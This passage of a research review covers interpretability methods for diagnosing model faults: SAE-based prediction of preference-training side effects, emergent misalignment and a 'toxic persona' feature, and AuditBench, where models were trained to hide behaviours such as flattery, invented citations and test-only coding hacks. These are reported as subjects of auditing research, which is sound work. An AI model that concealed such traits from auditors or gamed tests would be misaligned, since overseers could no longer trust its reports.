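| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0 (90.0) | 14.3 (100.0) | 5.1 (97.6) | 3.4 (96.4) |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4 (88.4) | 19.7 (97.6) | 5.0 (94.0) | 0.3 (85.6) |

Both remedies repaired the safeguards while keeping general accuracy within about one percentage point of ordinary DPO. Bhalla and colleagues favour reward shaping, which reduced harmful answers the most. But in three of the four models, it also led to more refusals of harmless requests than SFT alone had. Removing pairs looks like the better compromise for many uses, because it brought harmful answers down to the SFT level or below and the models answered more harmless requests than they had after SFT.

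The repair depended little on the SAE. The refusal scores came from a direction that the researchers found by comparing activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and an ordinary safety test would have revealed the fault after training. The predictions gave an earlier warning and identified examples that a person could read.

Steering worked less well at first. The researchers steered the preferred answers away from refusal, expecting training to compensate by strengthening refusal, but the refusal direction had less effect in the trained model. Steering the rejected answers worked better, reducing harmful answers in the 70-billion-parameter model to 8.8%, compared with 17.9% for the first approach. Prompting during training did not consistently improve safeguards.

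### Narrow behaviours

Bhalla and colleagues used the version of the method that starts from prompts to identify four more specific behaviours. They wrote 100 test prompts for each and compared Llama-3.1-8B before DPO, after ordinary DPO, and after DPO with the remedy that worked best.

| Behaviour | SFT | DPO | Best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links on sensitive subjects (total) | 37 | 412 | 354 |
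| Praise for the user in physics questions (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Naming a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Features of a crude genre of fan fiction (average score) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |

All four behaviours increased, as predicted. The physics case is the best evidence that the method can find changes ordinary tests miss. General tests of sycophancy showed little change after DPO, yet the model had begun to praise users who sent it physics prompts full of nonsense equations. Few developers would have thought to test for this. However, the researchers chose these four behaviours because they were striking, and they don't report how many other specific predictions they checked, so the method's success rate is unknown.

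The remedies were much less successful than the predictions. The best one for links undid 15% of the increase, and the best one for physics undid 44%. Only the reduction in links was statistically significant.

These failures also cast doubt on how well the method finds the training examples responsible for a change, which Goodfire presents as one of its strengths. To reduce invented links, the researchers removed all 9,732 pairs whose preferred answer matched a search for web addresses, or 3.75% of Dolci, and most of the increase remained. After they removed the group of prompts about benchmarks, the model named benchmarks slightly more often, 28% of the time. Removing the fan-fiction group left that score at 3.91. If these pairs had been the main cause, most of the increase should have disappeared. The method correctly predicted what would change, but the model must also have learned these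 behaviors from other data.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that each of these behaviours is mixed up with broader ones. They found much more fan fiction of this kind in the SFT data, so the model already had the behaviour before DPO, and DPO pairs on other subjects could have amplified it. They also argue that Dolci contains too few examples for the remedies to act on.

As support, they show that reward shaping works when the data express a trait clearly. It made the model more playful across all subjects, though at the strongest setting general accuracy fell by 10.7 percentage points. When they applied it to only about 6,400 pairs, it also made the model's creative writing more poetic, and accuracy stayed within a percentage point of ordinary DPO. But more pairs than that, 9,732, had links, so a shortage of examples does not convincingly explain the result for links.

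### A planted trait

Bhalla and colleagues also deliberately added a fault to the training data. They rewrote about 5% of the SFT answers to mention goblins, and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with new ones in which only the preferred answer mentioned them. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated benchmark questions.

All four remedies greatly reduced the trait. Removing individual words worked well because the trait is the use of a particular word, but this remedy was less reliable for broader traits that the researchers planted the same way, such as formality and overconfidence.

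This experiment tests the remedies more than the predictions. The researchers knew what trait they had planted, and they built the goblin direction from a separate set of answers written with and without goblins. Goodfire states that its method also identified the trait, but the paper describes only how the trait was removed. In a stronger test of the predictions, one team would plant a trait and another would search for it without being told what it was.

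### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used features to anticipate a broader side effect of training, called emergent misalignment. When developers fine-tune a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, it often starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

The OpenAI team ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after such fine-tuning and ranked 2.1 million SAE features by how much their activity had risen. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000. The most influential feature responds to the speech of morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models.

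The rise in this one feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. The feature was already substantially more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The test first detected misalignment at 25% bad examples for health advice and at 75% for code.

This is an early warning rather than a prediction from the dataset, because the developer has to fine-tune the model before measuring the feature. The 5% result shows that more of the same data would cause trouble, but not whether the model was already slightly misaligned then in a way the test missed.

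The search also began with prompts chosen to bring out the bad behaviour. When Wang and colleagues ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three features for sarcasm were still among the top 100. A developer could therefore find these features without knowing what to look for, but would have to recognise that they mattered among many others. Fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment, and choosing those examples did not require an SAE.

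Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They selected about 30 suspicious features per model, but only 20% of these caused misalignment when they steered with them. How much a feature had risen during fine-tuning did not predict how strong its effect was.

They next searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did.

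A dataset can therefore activate a feature strongly without teaching the model to act on it. Bhalla and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, since a feature that is equally active in both cancels out. Ordinary text has no rejected version to compare against, so counting its active features could predict many changes that training would not cause.

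A decrease in a feature's activity can matter as much as an increase. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features had also become less active in misaligned models, and that restoring their activity could make the models behave well again. A developer who monitored only toxic persona features would miss these decreases.

### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. The method starts with a trait that the developer names, such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to extract a vector automatically from a short description of the trait. A language model answers questions with instructions to show the trait and with instructions to avoid it, and the vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases. Developers can use the vector to monitor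 the trait or steer the model away from it.

Such a vector can also be used to predict the effect of training on preference data. If the preferred answers lie further along the vector than the rejected ones, training should strengthen the trait. Bhalla and colleagues calculated this difference before training and used it as the score in reward shaping for the playful and poetic models. This method needs no SAE, but it covers only traits that somebody has thought of. A developer might well check for sycophancy in general, but probably not for flattery confined to nonsense physics.

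This kind of prediction works only if the vector means the same thing before and after training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona directions form early in pretraining and still steer the model after post-training, and that post-training mostly changes how strongly the model expresses them. This supports using the pre-DPO model to measure a dataset.

The side effects of training on a dataset can also depend on which layers the developer trains. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that an unsafe persona spread less readily to other subjects when the fine-tuning updates were deeper in the network. Predicting side effects therefore requires considering the training method as well as the data.

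## Whether people can find the fault from an explanation

A developer has to notice the fault in an unfamiliar network before repairing it. To test whether explanations help people do this, researchers build a fault into a network, show people the explanations and see whether they find the fault. In many of these tests, the explanations contained some trace of the fault, but the people reading them missed it or were not sure enough to act.

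### Faults planted in an image classifier

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a small network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When they showed it skies and bamboo without animals, it still gave the matching answer 97% of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds.

They then applied 15 attribution methods, which map how much each pixel contributed to the network's answer. For this network, an ideal map would highlight the background and leave out the animal. They compared the real maps with this ideal using structural similarity, a score for how alike two images look (near 0 for unrelated images, 1 for identical ones). Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second ideal, which weighted the background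 by the method's own map of the same scene without the animal. This standard is easier because it compares each method partly with itself.

The choice of method matters more than these scores show. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar test with cats in bedrooms and aeroplanes on coasts. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the image changes from black to its normal brightness, scored 0.25 against the ideal map. A variant that also averages over noisy copies of the image and squares the result scored 0.81. In the birds-and-dogs test, integrated gradients had the highest score against the first ideal map, and a method that squares the average over noisy copies had one of the two lowest. The squared methods in the two tests are not identical, but a developer could not safely pick a method from either ranking.

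Attribution maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training photographs. They compared the map for a mislabelled photograph with the map from a network trained on the same photograph with its correct label. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so people would have little to notice. Ranking the training photographs by their estimated influence on the network's error worked better in a small trial. Someone reading down the list would have to check about 11% of the training set on average, compared with about half in a random order.

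Some maps barely depend on the part of the network that makes the decision. When the researchers replaced the weights in the last layers of an ImageNet network with random ones, several methods still produced almost the same maps, including the method Zeiler and Fergus had used on AlexNet. This does not refute their diagnosis, which concerned the first two layers, but such maps are poor evidence of why a network chose one answer over another.

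In the user study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Most had some machine learning experience. They saw photographs, the predicted breeds and attribution maps, and rated whether each network was ready to sell on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings for three of the networks. SmoothGrad is an attribution method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

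| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the network trained on random labels mainly because its predictions were wrong, and few mentioned the maps. The network that relied on backgrounds was a better test of the explanations, because the researchers ran it on images of dogs against the backgrounds it had learned, where its predictions would have looked correct. Most participants said the maps did not highlight what they expected, but their ratings varied widely and some would still have sold the network.

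With integrated gradients, the mean rating was 3.05 for this faulty network and 2.81 for the sound one, so those maps did not help people notice the fault. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps seem to have helped, but nobody rated the networks without seeing any maps, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Looking for an unknown fault

Someone who already suspects that a network relies on the background can check whether a map highlights it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied cases where nobody has that suspicion. They used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, and marked the training images of one class with a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the mark to images of other classes made it assign more than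 85% of them to the marked class, and as sound if it assigned fewer than 10% of them to that class.

They used structural similarity to measure three things:

- **Known fault:** how closely the faulty network's map of a marked image matches an ideal map that highlights only the mark. A high score is good.
- **Unknown fault:** how closely the faulty network's map of an unmarked image matches the sound network's map of it. A high score means there is nothing to notice.
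- **False alarm:** how closely the sound network's map of a marked image matches the ideal map for the faulty network. A high score means the map wrongly suggests that the network uses the mark.

These results are for the hospital tag on hand X-rays. Guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals as it works backwards through the network.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
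|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fault | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown fault | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag nearly as much when the network did not rely on it as when it did, so a bright spot on the tag is weak evidence of a fault. For the blurred background, the known-fault scores were only 0.13 to 0.21, so the maps hardly showed that fault even to someone looking for it.

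Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag, but their figures clearly support this only for guided backpropagation. For the other three methods, the maps from the faulty and sound networks had a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4, which is weak on the paper's own scale, so the maps were visibly different. It would help to know how much the maps of two sound networks differ. Even if the difference is real, a developer usually has no sound copy of the network for comparison, and would have to recognise the faulty network's map as odd on its own.

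The researchers also tried TCAV, which tests for concepts the user chooses. The user collects examples of a concept, such as X-rays with a hospital tag, and trains a linear probe to separate them from other images. TCAV measures how sensitive the score for a class is to changes along the probe's direction. When the researchers tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only the bones and joints that a radiologist would examine, the scores for the faulty and sound networks did not differ significantly.

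An automatic search for concepts might avoid the need to guess. The researchers divided the images into segments and treated each segment as a candidate concept. The segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the images, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

A second user study, with 200 people, included a group who saw only the predictions. Only some participants knew in advance that the network might rely on spurious signals. The table gives median ratings on the same 1-to-5 scale.

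| Explanation | Not warned: sound | Not warned: faulty | Warned: sound | Warned: faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people without a warning, since no group clearly rejected the faulty network. However, people who saw no explanation rated the faulty network as highly as the sound one, while those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated it a point lower. This is an improvement, but probably too small to stop a deployment.

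Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV gave the faulty network a median rating of 2. But the warning also took a point off their rating of the network without the fault, so it may have made them more suspicious in general without helping them tell the two apart.

### Describing groups of errors

Another approach uses a slice discovery algorithm to group similar images on which a network often fails. A person then describes what the images in each group have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether these descriptions are correct, using errors that an ordinary network makes rather than planted faults.

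The network detected objects in everyday photographs. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 sets of 20 photographs, chosen by one of two algorithms (Domino or PlaneSpot) or drawn at random from the network's errors. For each set, they described a kind of photograph on which they thought the network did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then looked for photographs matching each description and found enough to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object.

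| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Domino doubled the success rate, a statistically significant improvement, but PlaneSpot's advantage was not significant. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong, and a developer who acted on a wrong one might collect photographs that the network did not need.

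The participants also had no easy way to tell which descriptions to trust. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted a description, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions based on the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms look for errors. Suppose a network finds 90% of the giraffes that stand beside trees. An algorithm could still put 20 photographs of the giraffes it missed into one set, and anyone who saw the set would conclude that trees confuse the network.

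People also described the same photographs differently. Three participants saw each set. Among the sets that the algorithms produced, all three descriptions were equivalent for only 25% and all different for 30%.

Even a correct description does not show which fix the network needs, because the network could lack a feature for broccoli on pizza, mix that feature with others, or rely on the wrong one.

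### Letting people test their guesses

Several of Johnson's participants wanted to check their descriptions against more photographs. With an intervention, a person can check a guess about an internal feature just as directly. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a tool for doing this with CLIP. For each photograph, the tool ranks CLIP's SAE features by

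$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j},$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ and $y$ is the score for the predicted label. For each feature, the user sees a short description and the images that activate it most. A slider then sets $m_j$ between −1 and 1 and changes the activation to

$$a_j' = a_j(1 + m_j),$$

so −1 removes the feature and 1 doubles it. The tool immediately shows the new prediction.

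In one task, CLIP misclassified photographs because of words written on them. In the other, changing a man to a woman shifted CLIP's prediction towards a lower-status job. Participants first used the attributions alone and then the sliders.

| Outcome | Misleading text | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the fault | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the feature responsible | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
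| Corrected the prediction | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average number of attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Six of the eight participants stated a guess before moving a slider, and the other two explored until something worked. Seven tried removing a suspicious feature, but only two tried strengthening a helpful one. Before they had the sliders, two participants said they strongly trusted the explanations because they seemed plausible. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes, which is a better reason than plausibility.

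However, these success rates are weak evidence that participants diagnosed the faults. The tool displayed the correct label, so a participant could keep moving sliders until the prediction matched it. One person corrected the text task on the fourth attempt without noticing the problem or identifying the feature behind it. The faults were also easy to see in the photographs themselves, and one participant asked for a case they could not have worked out alone.

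The study had no control group, and everyone did the tasks in the same order. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that practice could explain some of the changes they saw. The interviews show that practitioners can use such a tool and how they use it. They don't show whether practitioners find more faults with sliders than with attributions or the photographs alone. A stronger study would use faults that can't be seen in any single photograph and randomly assign people to attributions alone, working sliders, or sliders for randomly chosen features.

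Each correction also applied to only one photograph. Removing a "woman" feature might change "nurse" to "doctor" in one photograph but make predictions worse in others. Three participants pointed out that correcting single cases does not show that a change works in general, and three worried about side effects on other features. Only one of the eight participants understood what the slider did to the activation.

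### AI agents as readers

An AI agent can test far more guesses than a person can in a 40-minute interview. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built an agent that guesses which attribute an image model relies on, generates or edits images to test the guess, and draws a conclusion. It then creates new images that should score high or low if the conclusion is right, and starts again if the scores do not fit. On 130 models with planted faults of 18 types, its conclusions improved as it repeated this cycle. It also found that CLIP uses classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, uses crossings to detect pedestrians.

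This agent never reads the model's internal features, so its success is evidence that testing guesses works rather than evidence for feature-level explanations. The planted faults were also simple. Li and colleagues made each one by lowering an object detector's score whenever a second detector failed to find the chosen attribute.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) directly compared internal explanations with other tools. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each version and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if any of the guesses was right.

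With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the most useful additional tool, another model wrote many varied opening passages and the tested model continued them as plain text, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. An SAE helped little overall. Across all five tools that used the model's internals, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models but fell by three to four points on the models trained most strongly against confessing.

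The SAE did help in one case, with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. With the varied text passages, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

In another case, the agent failed to use a good clue in the explanation. A model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that checking a guess against evidence is easier than coming up with the right guess, and that more capable agents may do better. The user studies suggest that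 people also have trouble coming up with the right guess.

The choice of inputs may also have limited the SAE's performance. The agent saw features from only 50 general prompts, and a behaviour that appears only in particular conversations may barely show up in features from such prompts. X-rays without the hospital tag presented a similar problem.

A developer who has fine-tuned a model can at least compare it with the earlier version. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Minder and colleagues in which an agent compared activations from before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. But narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's representations, so faults that develop during ordinary training may be harder to find this way.

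## Whether the diagnosis is what causes the improvement

A developer may find a fault in an explanation, apply the remedy it suggests, and see the network improve without the diagnosis being the reason. The remedy may help for an unrelated reason, or the feature behind the diagnosis may be an artefact of the tool that found it. Even a correct diagnosis may lead to a worse repair than a simple rule would.

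### Gains that random explanations also produce

In visual question answering, a network answers a question about a photograph, such as "What sport is this?" Networks often learn to answer from the question alone, because some answers are much more common than others. The dataset VQA-CPv2 reveals this by using different common answers in the test than in training. For example, "tennis" might be the most common answer to questions about sports in training but rare in the test.

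Two methods, HINT and SCR, try to break the habit with human explanations. People mark the regions of a photograph that matter for the question, and the training objective rewards the network for depending on those regions. Both methods measure this dependence by the sensitivity of answer $a$ to region $i$,

$$S(a, v_i) = \sum_k \frac{\partial P(a)}{\partial v_{i,k}},$$

where $v_i$ is the list of numbers that describes the region and $P(a)$ is the probability of the answer. HINT penalises the network if its ranking of regions by sensitivity differs from the human ranking. SCR penalises it if an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does, or if the most influential region supports a wrong answer even more strongly.

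Both methods raised test accuracy by eight or nine points. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested whether the human explanations caused these gains. They trained the same network again with the human scores reversed, so that it had to depend on the irrelevant regions. They also tried random scores, either fixed at the start or redrawn on each pass through the data.

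| Regions the network learned to depend on | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between relevant, irrelevant and random regions were not statistically significant. Treatment guided by the explanations improved on the untreated network by at least eight points, but the matched control improved on it by nearly as much, so almost none of the gain can be attributed to the explanations.

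Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. The extra objective interferes with learning, so the network partly forgets which answers were common. Accuracy on the training questions did fall, from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. On VQAv2, a dataset where the common answers are the same in training and testing, the methods lowered accuracy on new questions from 64.4% to between 59.1% and 61.5%.

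If this account is right, a cruder form of interference should work too. The researchers tried one that uses no explanations at all:

$$L = \text{BCE}(P, A) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(P, 0)$$

BCE is the ordinary loss for yes-or-no predictions, $P$ lists the predicted scores for all possible answers, and $A$ lists the correct scores. The second term penalises the network for giving any answer, right or wrong. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training data raised test accuracy to 48.9%.

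The general diagnosis, that the network relied too much on common answers, was therefore probably correct. The detailed part of the explanation, the location of the answer in the photograph, made no difference to the improvement. The relevant regions did have some effect inside the network. More of its correct answers depended on the right region than in the other versions, but the share was still only 30% with HINT and 20% with SCR.

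Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that such tests did not test the explanations fairly. The networks usually receive a list of objects from a separate detector, which makes mistakes. If the detector has mistaken a cow for something else, training the network to depend on that object can't teach it to recognise cows. In their main dataset, only 30% of the training questions came with all the relevant objects correctly described.

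They corrected the training inputs using human annotations and tested the networks on questions for which the detector had found everything relevant. Besides HINT and SCR, they tried AttAlign, which increases the network's attention to relevant objects, and a combination of several objectives from *VisFIS* (2022). The table gives accuracy on questions whose common answers differ from those in training.

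| Guidance | Ordinary training inputs | Corrected training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 62.5% |
| HINT | 54.8% | 64.2% |
| SCR | 56.1% | 64.3% |
| AttAlign | 55.3% | 66.2% |
| VisFIS | 57.6% | 68.8% |

With corrected inputs, every method helped by about two to six points. Earlier studies chose the relevant objects by position alone, and more than half of those objects were irrelevant, so comparing them with the right objects gives a partial control. Using the right objects added 2.4 points for VisFIS and 2.2 for AttAlign, but only 0.7 for HINT and 0.4 for SCR. So correct explanations can matter when the input contains what they refer to, although they still mattered little for HINT and SCR, the two methods that Shrestha and colleagues studied.

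### Knowing where a fact is stored

A language model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". One way to change that answer that seems sensible is to find the layer that stores the fact and edit its weights. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gets right.

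They located each fact with a method called causal tracing:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save its activations. In this example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the words "The Space Needle". The probability drops to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the saved activations in a few neighbouring layers, and see how much of the probability returns.

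The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

$$T = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If restoring layers 4 to 8 brought the probability back to 0.462, the effect would be 0.461/0.922, or 0.5. The researchers then used ROME, an editing method that changes one weight matrix in one layer, to replace the true answer with a false one. They measured success by the rewrite score,

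$$R = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{new answer}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})},$$

which is 1 if the edited model is certain of the new answer and 0 if nothing has changed.

If location mattered, edits should work best in layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13). Across nine layers, the choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

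The first of these figures is less impressive than it looks because ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last. That left little variation to explain, and most of it probably came from the last layer. The wider set of experiments, which included three other editing methods and tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact, is more convincing. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

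Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing shows where the model carries the information, but that doesn't establish where to change it. They do credit tracing with a more general insight, because it drew attention to the last word of the subject, where ROME works better than at other words. But a developer editing a particular fact would do better to ignore the tracing result and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

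Researchers also often argue in the other direction, treating a successful edit as proof that they have found the right place in the model. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show how weak this proof can be. They used probes to find the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model, whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple "truthful" direction at those heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same at random heads, as a matched control, usually didn't.

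They then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads instead of using the simple direction. Random heads now often did as well as the located ones, and about as well as unrestricted fine-tuning. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were enough on their own, and none of the five had scored well on the probe. The located heads had passed the first control because the simple edit used the same activation statistics as the probe that chose them. A control can therefore favour the diagnosis if the remedy suits the diagnosed location better than it suits other locations.

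Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) give a good defence of localisation in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They edited facts about which sport an athlete plays in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Like Hase and colleagues, they found that using causal tracing to choose where to edit worked no better than updating the whole model. But they also located the layers where the model looks up the sport, by finding where a probe for the sport suddenly becomes accurate. They then fine-tuned only the feed-forward blocks in those layers. Their controls included random selections of the same size.

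The edits at the lookup layers held up better. When asked about the edited facts in multiple-choice form, these models gave the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. Retraining on half of the original facts brought back as much as 63% of the other half in models edited by causal tracing, but only about 20% in models edited at the lookup layers. The advantage was much smaller when the task covered a whole category, such as changing the sport of every basketball player instead of a few chosen athletes.

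Guo and colleagues started from a theory of how the model recalls a fact in stages. The theory predicts that editing the later stage, which only turns the stored sport into an answer, will fail when the question takes a different form. This diagnosis is more detailed than a map of important layers, and an ordinary rewrite score would not have tested its prediction.

Two studies from 2026 avoid the problem of not knowing where a model stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models on the personal details of invented people, and training on each group of people could change only a randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied methods for making a model forget and checked whether these changed the right weights more than others. On email addresses in their smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. A simple method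 that was given the true location scored 0.915.

Both methods made the model stop giving the addresses. But after further fine-tuning on other people's details, the model leaked fewer addresses if the forgetting had taken place at the true location. There was no such advantage for phone numbers or driving licences. The two methods also use different training objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location.

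Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, also planted facts in known parts of a model, and their localisation score identified the right part almost perfectly (0.981 on the same scale). Yet editing the part that stored the fact was the better choice for only 17 of 36 facts. LoRA was better for 35 of the 36, so a developer could have chosen well almost every time by always using LoRA, without locating the facts.

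They propose scoring each group of weights by what the planned update would do there. If $u$ is the direction of the update and $\nabla \ell_q$ is the gradient of a test loss $q$, both restricted to group $g$, the predicted effect and the score are

$$e_{g,q} = -\langle \nabla \ell_q,\, u \rangle_g, \qquad s(g) = \frac{e_{g,\text{forget}} - \max(e_{g,\text{retain}},\, e_{g,\text{protect}},\, 0)}{|e_{g,\text{neutral}}| + \epsilon}.$$

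If the losses are given suitable signs, the numerator is the expected forgetting minus the worst expected damage to other knowledge, and the denominator lowers the score of groups where the update would have broad side effects. Selecting groups by this score, then checking later whether to change the selection, did better than ten other ways of choosing weights in 19 of 20 comparisons, though several margins were close to zero. The groups selected for two different forgetting objectives shared only about a quarter of their members. This suggests that the best place to edit depends on the edit, which can't be learned from an account of where the fact is stored.

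### Features that depend on the SAE

Many of the diagnoses in earlier sections rest on SAE features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how many real features an SAE finds. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct values for both the total number of features and the number active at a time.

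When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. The test is demanding, since the earlier rule of thumb puts the interference at around $\sqrt{20/100}$, or 0.45. But the bias towards common features is a problem for diagnosis, because a small network loses rare features first and a training set is most likely to lack them.

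Real models come without a list of true features, so the researchers deliberately handicapped SAEs and checked whether their scores on the usual evaluations dropped. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. In a third, the encoder weights that determine when each feature is active stayed random. The table compares typical scores for the language model Gemma-2-2B.

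| Evaluation | Fully trained SAE | Handicapped SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions in words | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one attribute but not others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results do not establish that random features work as well as learned ones. The reconstruction score, at least, seems to come from the version whose directions could move. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to the start. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only 0.02, so a direction has plenty of room to learn while staying near its start. If only the directions are frozen, the encoder can still learn when to activate each feature, so a description of when the feature activates may be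 accurate.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude, more narrowly, that good scores on these evaluations don't establish that an SAE has found the model's own features. A handicapped SAE would also be a useful control when testing a remedy. In the feature-coverage study, for example, one could use it to list the missing features and write examples for those. If the detector of harmful requests improved as much as it did with the original list, the learned directions would not explain why the list was useful.

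Another way to check a feature is to retrain the SAE. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as the same feature only if the encoder and decoder gave the same pairing and both had a cosine similarity above 0.7.

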